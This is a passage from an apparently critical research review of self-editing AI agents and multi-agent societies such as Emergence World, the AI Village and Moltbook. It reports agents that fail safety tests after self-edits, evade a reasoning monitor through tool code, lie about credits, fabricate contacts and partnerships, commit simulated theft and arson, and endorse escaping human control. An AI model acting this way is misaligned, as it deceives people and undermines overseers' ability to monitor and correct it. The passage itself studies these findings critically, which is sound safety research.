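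They don't simply run a fixed set of tasks. For each sequence, an automated pipeline works as follows:

1. It starts with 12 possible learning tasks and 12 possible safety tests.
2. It keeps five learning tasks that lead to a successful self-edit, and five safety tests that a non-evolving copy of the agent passes.
3. It rewrites each task up to five times. For the safety tests, it looks for a version that the evolved agent fails and the copy passes.
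4. An LLM judge gives an attribution score from 1 to 5 for how far the failure can be traced to an earlier self-edit. The failure counts only if the score is at least 4.

The evolved agents failed 316 of the final 720 tests, or 44%:

| Group (240 tests each) | Failed by the evolved agent |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 30% |
| All models, editing tools | 56% |
| All models, editing instructions | 39% |
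| All models, editing memory procedures | 37% |

The copies failed none. Self-editing also made the agents more useful, raising the share of these tasks that they completed from 36% to 47%.

The copies have a perfect record because the search selects tests that the copy passes and looks for ones that the evolved agent fails. The 44% shows that a determined tester can find such failures, but it isn't an estimate of how common they are.

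Chance could also produce some of these pairs. Suppose two identical agents each have an independent 25% chance of failing a test. The first will fail and the second will pass in 19% of attempts. A search that tries an original test and five rewrites would find at least one such pair 71% of the time. The attribution judge should reject most of these coincidences, so its accuracy is important. Das and colleagues compared the safety and task-completion judges with human annotators, but they don't report doing the same for the attribution judge.

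The results for all the versions the pipeline tried are more informative. Evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). Only the evolved agent failed in 514 pairs, only the copy in 242, and both in 591, so more than half of the evolved agents' failures also occurred in the copies. The difference of 8 percentage points is still substantial, although the search may have inflated it by favouring tests on which evolved agents did worse. Das and colleagues report a very small p-value, but their test treats all attempts as independent, even though many are rewrites of the same task.

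The comparison with a copy also can't identify which edit caused a failure. Das and colleagues acknowledge that this would require a second agent that differs only in that edit.

The researchers also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before its answer goes out. With Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs after edits to instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% after edits to tools, because the problem may be in the tool's code and never appear in the reasoning. For example, one agent wrote a trip-planning tool that hid booking references only when the agent switched on an option to do so.

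### When an agent's own mistakes fill its memory

Agents can also store lessons that were wrong from the start. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls this the Self-Confirmation Trap. In its example, an agent tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. After the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. The paper proposes having other agents extract the lesson and storing it only if all the reviewers agree.

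*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* measured how such errors spread. Most runs of its experiment ended at one of two extremes. The memory started with ten records about an invented company, up to nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight records at random, answered a question from them and added its answer to the memory without deleting any records.

The outcome depended mostly on the copy function, which is the probability that the agent gives a false answer given the share of retrieved records that are false. Agents became more likely to repeat the error as they retrieved more false records, so chance differences early in a run tended to grow. If nine of the first ten records are false and every new answer is too, 159 of the final 160 records are false, or 99.4%. Several runs came very close to this limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model, still ended up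 with a mostly false memory in all 20 of its runs.

Corrections work best early because the memory is still small. Adding one true record to a memory that is 90% false lowers the false share to 82% if the memory holds ten records, but only to 89.4% if it holds 150. In the experiment, 47% of runs without corrections ended with a mostly false memory. The same number of corrections reduced this to 20% when they came early, 33% when they were spread out and 40% when they came late. The order was the same when the researchers repeated the comparison with 220 runs per schedule.

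Accepting only answers that were consistent with the memory made matters worse, because most of the memory was already false. The experiments retrieved records at random, which deployed agents rarely do, so the exact results may not carry over. Switching to retrieval by similarity of meaning changed the share of runs that went wrong by 50 percentage points in one setting. Agents also copied false records less often when the records concerned real facts that the model could already reproduce reliably.

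### When stored feedback helps

With reliable feedback, the same cycle can make agents much better at their work. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had agents handle 97 simulated banking requests four times each. After each attempt, the agent could store a rule describing a situation and what to do in it. One version of the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, while another was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

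| Memory | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Lessons from success or failure | 10.3% | not tested |
| Lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's lessons from corrections, frozen | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Both models did better with lessons the other had written than with none. But the lessons came from the same 97 tasks used in the test. On the first attempt at each task, agents with a memory did about as well as those without, even though the memory was gaining lessons from other tasks during that round. The gains therefore came mainly from repeating the same tasks. That is useful for a bank with recurring requests, but it isn't evidence that the lessons help with new tasks.

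The feedback in this experiment was always correct, unlike the customer ratings that misled the refund agent. Each condition ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. They didn't test safety. Their format, in which each rule covers one situation, might still limit overgeneralisation because it keeps the conditions that agents often leave out of free-form notes.

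### Several agents with one memory

Sharing lessons can help agents that serve different people, but sharing everything can make them perform worse. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let such agents pool their methods while keeping each user's preferences separate. This raised the success rate on steps of web tasks by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with agents that had only their own user's history. The results were mixed when agents could also retrieve other users' preferences. On a coding benchmark, Gemma's score fell from 56.2 with its own user's memory to 50.1 with all users' memory, while Qwen's rose slightly.

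The pool was fixed during the web and coding tests, so new mistakes couldn't spread. In a third test, with tasks such as arranging deliveries and travel, the pool was updated as the agents worked, but only with lessons from fully successful tasks. Sharing methods raised average success in that test by 1.3 to 2.5 points. This is evidence that a shared memory with a strict outside check can help, but it doesn't show what happens without the check.

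*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that errors in a shared memory can spread faster than safety checks on individual agents can contain them, because every agent trusts the memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents passed misaligned goals to others through shared files. The researchers had put those goals in the agents' instructions, so the experiment shows that such goals can spread, but not that they would arise on their own. The same survey reports that a shared memory can return one user's records to another, and that separating the records or checking who owns them can prevent this.

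The main experiments on harmful lessons, by Shao, Zhao, Das, Liang and their colleagues, didn't test whether agents with separate users pass such lessons to each other through a shared memory. Tablan and colleagues' results make such transfer plausible, since each model used rules the other had written. Researchers could test this by letting one agent write an overly broad note, such as permission to skip confirmations, and counting how often agents serving other users act on it.

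## Simulated societies that run for days or weeks

In most of the experiments described so far, agents had one narrow task, such as choosing a letter or fixing a program. Some researchers instead put agents in a simulated town with many things to do and let them run for days.

In an early example from 2023, Stanford researchers placed 25 agents in Smallville, a small virtual town, for two days. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports that the agents made friends and, after a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party, asked one another on dates. In Project Sid, the company Altera AI ran large populations of agents for four hours in the video game Minecraft, where they took up different jobs and spread a religion. Each project used models from a single company, so neither could show how an agent's behaviour depends on the models around it.

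### How Emergence World works

Akkil and colleagues designed Emergence World partly to study this question. They ran five copies of the same town for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. All four models were cheaper than their makers' best, and newer ones have since replaced them.

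Every world had the same ten roles, such as conflict mediator and resource strategist. The agents could visit more than 40 places, read live news and use over 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. They had fixed weights and three kinds of memory: a log of events, a diary and a record of their relationships.

Each agent's energy fell constantly, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more through grants that the agents awarded by vote. A proposal passed once 70% of the agents backed it, which in a full town meant the proposer and six others. The software then carried it out, for example by amending the constitution, adding a tool or removing an agent.

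The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Their instructions were also contradictory. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, but then described physical violence as criminal. Some models may have been more violent than others partly because they handled this contradiction differently, and that difference could appear on the first day.

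### Five worlds, eleven indicators

Akkil and colleagues scored each world on eleven indicators. The two that need a formula here are

violation rate = (successful punches, thefts and arsons) / (all actions)

approval rate = (votes in favour) / (all votes cast)

For rule-breaking, their official indicator is the running total, but this favours worlds that die early, so the table uses the rate. It covers ten of the indicators:

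| | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Violation rate | 0% | 5.3% | 4.6% | 0.4% | about 1.4% |
| Approval rate | 98% | 55–85% | high, few votes | no votes | near 55% |
| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88% | 94% | 65% | 24% | 100% |
| Standard tools that at least three agents used | 73% | 77% | 56% | 21% | 82% |
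| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
| Inequality of credits (Gini coefficient) | 0.48 | 0.51 | no survivors | no survivors | 0.59 |
| Articles added to the constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Tools the agents added | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eleventh indicator covers the relationships that agents declared. The Gemini world had the densest network, with 43 of 90 possible links.

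The Grok agents began fighting within hours and were all dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but cast no votes, and they died within a week because they neglected their survival. The Gemini agents all survived but kept burning buildings and attacking one another. All ten agents in the Claude world survived, committed no violations, and passed twelve measures on the first day.

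Akkil and colleagues describe the Claude world's 98% approval rate as rubber-stamping, but the voting rule may exaggerate the apparent conformity. A proposal passed automatically after six votes besides the proposer's, so the last three agents may not have had a chance to object. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this explanation.

Press reports used earlier figures. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, repeated a company blog post's totals of 683 crimes in the Gemini world and 183 in the Grok world. In that post, Akkil and colleagues reported 352 crimes in the mixed world, but their later paper counts 237.

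### The evidence for "normative drift"

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, and call this normative drift. Part of their evidence is that the Grok agents' violation rate was 4.6% with only other Grok agents and 0.4% in the mixed world. The Claude agents' rate rose from 0 to 0.04% (3 of 8,168 actions). Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations.

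Mixing models changes a society's total even if the agents have no effect on one another. A fairer comparison is with the number of violations that would have occurred if every model had kept the rate from its own world:

expected violations = sum over models of (actions in the mixed world × rate in the model's own world)

| Model | Actions in the mixed world | Expected violations | Actual violations |
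|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | about 5,200 | 276 | 219 |
| Grok | 2,277 | 105 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | about 1,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude | 8,168 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | about 16,700 | 385 | 237 |

The mixed world had 38% fewer violations than expected, mostly because of Grok. The company's blog post instead emphasised the Claude agents and suggested that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. However, Akkil and colleagues added that they weren't making causal claims about the models.

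The evidence about Claude is very thin, because all three violations came from one agent in one episode. On day 10, after Flora had burned down its home and the library, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The indicator is defined to count only punches, thefts and arsons, so by that definition Kade committed two violations, not three. In the Claude world, Kade took 1,826 actions. If the other nine agents there were as active, a rate of one such episode per 8,168 actions would produce about two in the whole run, and there would be none about 11% of the time by chance.

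Kade also had a reason to retaliate that no agent in the Claude world had, since nobody there burned anything down. A Claude agent might have reacted the same way on its first day, so Kade's reaction may have been retaliation rather than the adoption of a norm.

The change in Grok is much larger, but other differences between the worlds could explain part of it. The 4.6% rate covers all ten roles, while the Grok agents in the mixed world filled only three. For example, the conflict mediator, whose instructions recommended "physical confrontations", was in the first fight in the Grok world. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent had that role.

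Akkil and colleagues argue that violation rates depend on an agent's model, not its role. The agent in Kade's role had a violation rate of 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed world and 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the Grok world. But the agents around it also differed, and whether they affect violations is the point in dispute. The three Gemini agents shared the mixed world and ran on the same model, yet their rates ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%. Either their roles or individual histories mattered, or the rates vary a great deal by chance.

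With two or three agents per model, one unusual agent can determine the result. One agent, Blackbox, committed nine of the ten Grok violations. Having thousands of actions doesn't solve this problem, because agents in the same world affect one another and each world therefore counts as one observation. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the broad outcomes were consistent, but their figures come from one run per world. Publishing each model's violation rate in every run would show whether the drop for Grok is reliable.

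The explanation also needs to be more specific. Akkil and colleagues attribute the Grok agents' restraint to a "low-violation majority", but when they praise the Claude agents for continuing their research, they call the same population a "high-violation majority". Both descriptions have some basis, since most agents rarely broke the rules while two did so constantly. Unless it is clear which agents set the norm, the theory can explain a rise in violations as well as a fall.

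### Change over time or an effect of company?

Even if the difference for Grok is real, it doesn't show that any agent changed, because it is a difference between averages over whole runs, not between earlier and later behaviour. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers think agents committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That can't explain the Grok world, where five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Those agents behaved this way from the start, like the agents in Atif and colleagues' study that never adopted their assigned values.

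The averages also cover different periods, four days for the Grok world and 15 for the mixed world. If Grok agents became calmer with time, the longer run alone would lower their rate. An LLM judge labelled every action, and its daily counts allow a rough check. In the first four days, it flagged 315 actions in the Grok world and 47 in the mixed world. Even if the mixed world's three Grok agents were responsible for all 47, they averaged about 16 each, compared with about 32 each in the Grok world. The flags are imprecise because they include failed attempts and mentions of crimes, but they suggest that the difference was there almost from the beginning. That points to the agents around them or their roles rather than to gradual change.

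Deaths can also look like drift. Violations in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. According to the company's blog post, the total stopped rising when seven of the ten agents died. Mira, which had committed 102 violations, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Both Claude agents were among the three survivors. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed restraint. But the society became more peaceful at least partly because its membership changed, and it could have done so even if no agent had changed its behaviour.

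The Gemini world is better for detecting drift because all its agents survived. Its total rose in nearly a straight line, which means the agents broke rules at a roughly constant pace. The judge's flags did increase, from about 36 a day in the first week to 73 a day in the last, but the judge also counts mentions of past crimes, and agents may have written more of these as their memories filled up.

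Akkil also told Shaastra that crimes and hugs cascade. For example, an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour. This would be direct evidence of a feedback loop, but the paper doesn't report the analysis. Researchers could use the logs to test whether agents break more rules in the hour after an attack than at other times. They would also need to separate imitation from retaliation, for example by checking whether victims attack agents that did nothing to them.

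Moving agents between worlds would separate the effect of time from the effect of an agent's peers. Researchers could put a fresh Grok agent into the mixed world on day 10, and move an experienced Grok agent, with its memory, from the mixed world into a new Grok world. If only peers matter, the fresh agent should be peaceful immediately and the experienced agent should become violent. If the experienced agent stayed peaceful among violent peers, that would mean its history had changed it.

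### No crimes, but the most confirmed lies

Punches and thefts leave a record in the software, but lies don't. Akkil and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge all 70,489 actions in the five worlds for deception. They then compared each flagged statement with the record of credits, votes and other events:

| World | Flagged | Confirmed | Declared experiments | Wrongly flagged | Impossible to check |
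|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a typical lie, an agent told others that it had no credits and was about to shut down when it still had credits. One agent in the Grok world begged for a credit while it had about 15. In the 11 declared experiments, Claude agents spread false claims to see how others would react. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether these count as violations.

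The audit matters because the judge made many mistakes. The judge flagged true reports of theft and arson as fabrications, and it confused vote-buying with lying. In the mixed world, the audit confirmed only 12 of its 28 flags. The paper attributes 10 of those 12 to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, which makes 13, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Counting offers of corrupt deals would also overstate how many took place. In the Grok world alone, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five worlds, the audit confirmed only two vote trades and no completed bribes.

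The Claude world therefore had no crimes and the most confirmed deceptions, so a test of rule-breaking alone would have given it a perfect score. This doesn't show that Claude is the most deceptive model, because a lie to five agents counts as five, and the 29 flags in its world came from only about six episodes. The Grok world had four confirmed deceptions in four days, a similar daily rate to the Claude world's 18 over the full run. Lies about credits are also the easiest to confirm, whereas half the flags in the Gemini world concerned claims that nobody could check. The judge may have missed other lies, especially in the Gemini world, where the agents belong to the same model family as the judge.

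The judge flagged nothing in the Claude world on the first nine dates in the log, then 29 actions on the remaining eight. Six separate episodes spread at random would all fall on those last eight dates only about 1% of the time. This is a single run, and one agent's lie may have led to another's, so the evidence isn't strong. But it is the clearest sign of drift over time in the published results, although Akkil and colleagues don't discuss it.

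Several causes are possible. Credits may have become scarcer, agents may have copied a plea that had worked for another agent, or the world's new laws on testing public claims may have encouraged agents to experiment with false ones. Only copying would clearly be feedback from one agent's output to another's behaviour. Researchers should be able to check in the logs whether the agents that lied later had received earlier pleas.

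Akkil and colleagues also suggest that operators could predict a society's outcome from its first week, because the societies' crime totals had diverged by then. This would not have worked for honesty in the Claude world, where a one-week test would have found neither crimes nor lies.

### The AI Village: one society, observed for over a year

AI Digest, a British non-profit, has run a group of agents called the AI Village every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. The organisers usually set a new goal every week, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent adds notes to its memory about every 40 actions and rewrites the memory when it gets too long. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To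 Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Researchers can compare societies that started alike in Emergence World, but not in the Village, because there is only one. The Village can show what happens over a much longer period, with real websites and people, and its records let researchers follow a particular mistake from one agent to the next.

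In one case, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents accepted that the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. The organisers eventually removed o3 because it kept spreading false information. Kozobarich writes that memory can make such errors harder to correct, because after several rounds of summarising, an agent may keep a conclusion but lose the doubts that came with it. Other agents can then build on that conclusion.

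The organisers ran a contest to play as many video games as possible. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, agents stayed with the first game they had found. This is close to a paired control, and the feedback helped in this case. In a few other tests, one agent working alone was typically about as effective as the whole Village.

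Changes over time are harder to interpret. Tekofsky reports that agents in late 2025 fabricated less and stayed on task longer than those in the spring. But most of the comparisons are between different models, such as o3 and GPT-5.2, so the improvement comes largely from newer models joining. The organisers also closed the chat to the public and changed the agents' instructions during this period.

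Measuring deception is difficult here too. The organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Yet Claude agents also tried to send about 300 emails, most containing false claims about matters such as partnerships with charities, and agents often made false statements without stating any intention to deceive. Searching for stated intentions would miss these statements. Checking them against the facts, as in Emergence World, would catch them but couldn't separate lies from mistakes.

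Some expected problems haven't appeared. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* discusses OpenAI agents that misbehaved after receiving mostly impossible tasks. It reports that Village agents, by contrast, didn't resort to desperate measures when asked to reduce global poverty, perhaps because nobody rewards or selects them for success. Agents also write many guides for one another that, as Kozobarich observes, few read. Unread guides can't affect behaviour, so the amount of text agents produce is a poor measure of how strong the feedback is.

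Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most striking case of possible drift. In 2025 it spent two weeks misclicking, concluded that it was trapped and published a plea for help. Tekofsky notes that it had recorded repeated software errors in its memory, so it assumed the next misclick was a software error too. The organisers repaired its computer and talked to it. In 2026, it wrote a manifesto claiming that an adversary was sabotaging its system. This time, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the organisers asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that Gemini ran network tests, found no adversary and retracted the claim in one afternoon.

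The Village has had only one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one memory, so it isn't clear whether the model tends to reach such conclusions or whether this copy's early notes led it to them. To find out, the organisers could start several copies with empty memories and several with the old notes, and give them all the same computer and tasks.

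## Observation of Moltbook, a public network of agents

Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and had more than 150,000 agents within three days, according to Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). The AI Village, by comparison, had 27 agents in 2026. Moltbook works like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic communities called submolts. People may only watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to its owner's files and messaging apps.

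Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The site is still running, and in June it listed 2.9 million registered agents but described only about 207,000 of them as human-verified. Most of the research covers the site's first month, so the findings concern agents built on the models of early 2026.

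Moltbook lets researchers look for feedback between agents outside a laboratory, through the posts that agents read and the notes they save about them.

### How far people direct the agents

An agent's owner sets it up, directs it to join Moltbook and can describe its personality in a file named SOUL.md. The owner can also tell it at any time what to post. In the first days, people could post as somebody else's agent because Moltbook had left its database unsecured. The exposed data also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, an average of 88 each.

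Li tried to separate independent agents from prompted ones by their timing. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, look at the site and decide whether to post. An owner who tells an agent to post breaks this rhythm. Li therefore calculated, for each agent,

coefficient of variation = (standard deviation of the time between posts) / (average time between posts)

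An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classified scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. By this rule, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

The rule probably misses many independent agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours but posts on only a quarter of its visits, at random. Its score is √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, although nobody is prompting it. One long interruption can also push a regular agent above 1, so the result depends on how the calculation treats the 44 hours when a security breach took the site offline. The rule can also classify an agent as independent when its owner schedules advertisements at regular intervals. Li found no link between an agent's timing and promotional language in its posts.

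Li used the shutdown to test the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, a much larger share than among agents overall. This suggests that the owners of irregular agents were paying more attention. Their attention makes it more likely that they prompted their agents, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily dictate the posts.

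Moltbook became famous for agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and wrote manifestos against humanity. Using timing evidence, Li traced six viral phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts also distorted the site's totals. They wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened, and their share of activity then fell to 0.5%. A researcher who tracked only the average comment would have seen a sudden change in the society, even if every other agent had stayed the same.

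### How the average can hold still while posts vary

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether Moltbook's agents become more alike. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from sustained contact with other agents, beyond any change that would have happened anyway. Their data run to 8 February and contain 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents.

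They began with vocabulary. For sequences of one to five words, they calculated

birth rate on day t = (sequences that first appear on day t) / (sequences active on day t)

death rate on day t = (sequences that last appear on day t − 1) / (sequences active on day t − 1)

A sequence counts as active on every day from its first appearance to its last. Birth rates fell after the initial surge, but neither birth rates nor death rates approached zero, so the agents kept taking up new phrases and dropping old ones. This is only weak evidence against convergence, because any group that talks about current events will produce new phrases. The death rates for the last few days are also unreliable, since a phrase that came back on 10 February would count as dead.

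Li and colleagues converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After the first few days, the similarity between each day's average embedding and the next day's was close to 1, but the similarity between individual posts stayed low.

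A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. Half of the posts are about memory, at (0.5, 0.87), and half are about trading, at (0.5, −0.87). Two posts on the same topic have a similarity of 1, and two on different topics have a similarity of −0.5, so the average over all pairs is 0.25. The average post is at (0.5, 0) every day, although no agent ever writes a post like that. The two measures would respond to changes on the second day as follows:

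| What happens on day 2 | Similarity of the two daily averages | Average similarity between posts on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 0.25 |
| The agents swap topics | 1 | 0.25 |
| All agents write the same mixture of both topics, at (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| All agents write about memory | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, the agents have become identical but the daily average still points in the same direction, so a steady average doesn't rule out convergence. The low similarity between posts is better evidence that Moltbook stayed varied. Neither measure would detect agents that swapped topics, so Li and colleagues also followed individual agents.

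They removed posts that appeared more than 1,000 times word for word, so their result leaves out Moltbook's most repetitive content. Their data also end just before 9 February, when agents published 356,389 posts in the fixed format of mbc-20, a system for creating ("minting") and trading tokens on Moltbook. These made up 96% of that day's posts, according to *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The similarity between posts must have risen sharply, but it isn't clear whether the agents were copying one another or following their owners' instructions.

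### Agents that barely respond to one another

For each agent with at least ten posts, Li and colleagues compared the first half of its posts with the second:

drift = 1 − (cosine similarity between the average early post and the average late post)

Drift was generally modest, and the agents didn't move in a common direction. They were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

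Agents that posted more drifted less, but this could be due to sample size, as Li and colleagues partly acknowledge. Averages of fewer posts vary more by chance. If an agent never changes and its posts have an average similarity of 0.25 to one another, its measured drift would still be about 0.38 with ten posts, compared with 0.06 with 100.

The next test was whether agents respond to votes. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and looked at where the agent's next ten posts went:

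net progress = (change in distance from the low-scoring posts) − (change in distance from the high-scoring posts)

For example, if an agent's distance from its unpopular posts grows from 0.40 to 0.45 and its distance from its popular ones shrinks from 0.40 to 0.30, its net progress is 0.05 − (−0.10), or 0.15. On Moltbook, the agents' net progress centred on zero. The values looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so the agents didn't seem to be learning what was popular.

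Conversation partners had no measurable effect either. The researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the agent's writing moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents have strong inertia and that what they write depends mostly on their model or initial prompt. The shuffled and random baselines provide fairly convincing evidence against large, lasting effects of interaction, but the tests could miss smaller or briefer ones. Li's timing study cites a Gini coefficient of 0.979 for upvotes, where 1 would mean that a single post received all of them. With votes so concentrated, an agent's three "best" posts may have scored hardly more than its three "worst", which gives it little to learn from. The test of conversation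 partners needs about 40 posts per agent, but the average author wrote seven or eight. An influence that lasted only two or three posts would also nearly disappear in an average of 20.

A lack of feedback in the agents' contexts could explain much of the inertia. A vote or reply can affect an agent only if it enters the agent's context, and over 93% of comments on Moltbook received no reply. By contrast, in the laboratory naming games, where groups quickly agreed on a convention, the software put the result of every interaction into both agents' memories.

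Moltbook also seems to lack shared points of reference. In 45 posts, Li and colleagues asked for the site's most influential users or posts. Only 15 of these received comments, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

Moltbook looks more human at the level of the whole site. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds many of the statistical regularities of human online communities in more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents. This is compatible with inertia, because a few agents can write most of the posts, as a few people do on human forums, without influencing anyone. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that Moltbook is a "thin simulacrum" of human online behaviour, but leaves open that agents may be social in ways that look very different from human conversation.

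### Do agents abandon their personas?

Feng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Using data up to 28 February, they report that agents drift away from their personas, especially after a popular post. They measure this by comparing how similar an agent's public description of itself is to what it writes.

Among agents active for at least a week, the running average of this similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. But texts paired with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents had a typical similarity of 0.491, so the agents hardly reflected their own personas even on the first day. Only 5.8% of posts passed a threshold that 5% of random pairings would pass. As with Atif and colleagues' simulated survey respondents, most of the gap between persona and behaviour was probably there from the start.

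In a second test, Feng and colleagues compared what 9,214 agents posted before and after their most upvoted post. The posts' average similarity to the agent's persona fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of the agents showed a decline. The researchers attribute the decline to the reward, but similarity was falling over time anyway, so splitting each agent's history at a random date might show a decline too.

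Two features of Moltbook could explain the decline even if votes had no effect. New agents often introduce themselves, and an introduction resembles the agent's description. Also, minting posts, which express no personality, make up 57% of the dataset, and Feng and colleagues don't say they excluded them from this test. If a minting post had a similarity of 0.1 to the persona, minting posts would need to make up only 36% of agents' later posts to account for the entire drop. Researchers could check this by removing introductions and minting posts, then comparing popular agents with agents whose best post received almost no votes.

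The test also doesn't show that agents move towards upvoted content, although Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) summarise it that way in *The Moltbook Files*. An agent can move away from its persona without moving towards upvoted content. Li and colleagues measured movement towards popular posts directly and found none.

Feng and colleagues also argue that popularity makes agents post more. Among the agents with the most karma (accumulated votes), about 60% of posts came after the agent's most popular post, compared with about 35% among agents with little karma. Part of this difference could come from how many posts the agents wrote. If each of an agent's posts is equally likely to be its most popular, an agent with three posts will have written 33% of them after the most popular one on average, and an agent with 100 posts almost 50%.

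Their evidence of influence within a single thread is more plausible. When the opening post was hostile, 13.7% of the comments were hostile too, compared with 3.6% otherwise. A divisive topic could make both the post and the comments hostile, but agents very likely do respond to text in their context. They could do this without changing in any lasting way.

Feng and colleagues interpret complaints about the minting posts as agents enforcing a norm. They found 305 complaints, some in submolts that had no minting posts. However, there were roughly 597,000 minting posts, and the study doesn't test whether complaints made any agent stop posting them. Language models also learn from human forums that spam is unwelcome, so the complaints needn't reflect a norm that formed on Moltbook.

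### Threads that look like safety decay

Wang and colleagues present six cases from Moltbook as support for their argument that an isolated, self-evolving society can't stay safe. Each has a less alarming explanation:

| What happened | Wang and colleagues' interpretation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents joined an invented religion and wrote scriptures for it | Shared hallucination | Role-play, possibly at an owner's request |
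| Agents praised a call to "break the shackles" of human control | Mutual flattery | The models would agree with such a post on any day |
| Agents joined a discussion about destroying civilisation, and some added details | Gradual loss of safety | The same agents might have done so from the start |
| One agent posted an API key (a password for software), and others joked about it but advised replacing it | Collusion | The advice was sensible |
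| One agent repeated the same off-topic compliment | Collapse into repetition | A simple script that posts a fixed reply |
| Agents welcomed a proposal for a compressed machine language | Encryption that shuts out humans | Agents can praise a language without using it |

The discussion about destroying civilisation is worrying whatever its cause, because a safe agent shouldn't add details to such a plan. But a single thread can't show that the agents' behaviour decayed. Later replies often come from different agents, so a thread can become more extreme without any agent changing its behaviour. Showing the same opening post to fresh copies of those agents would provide a baseline.

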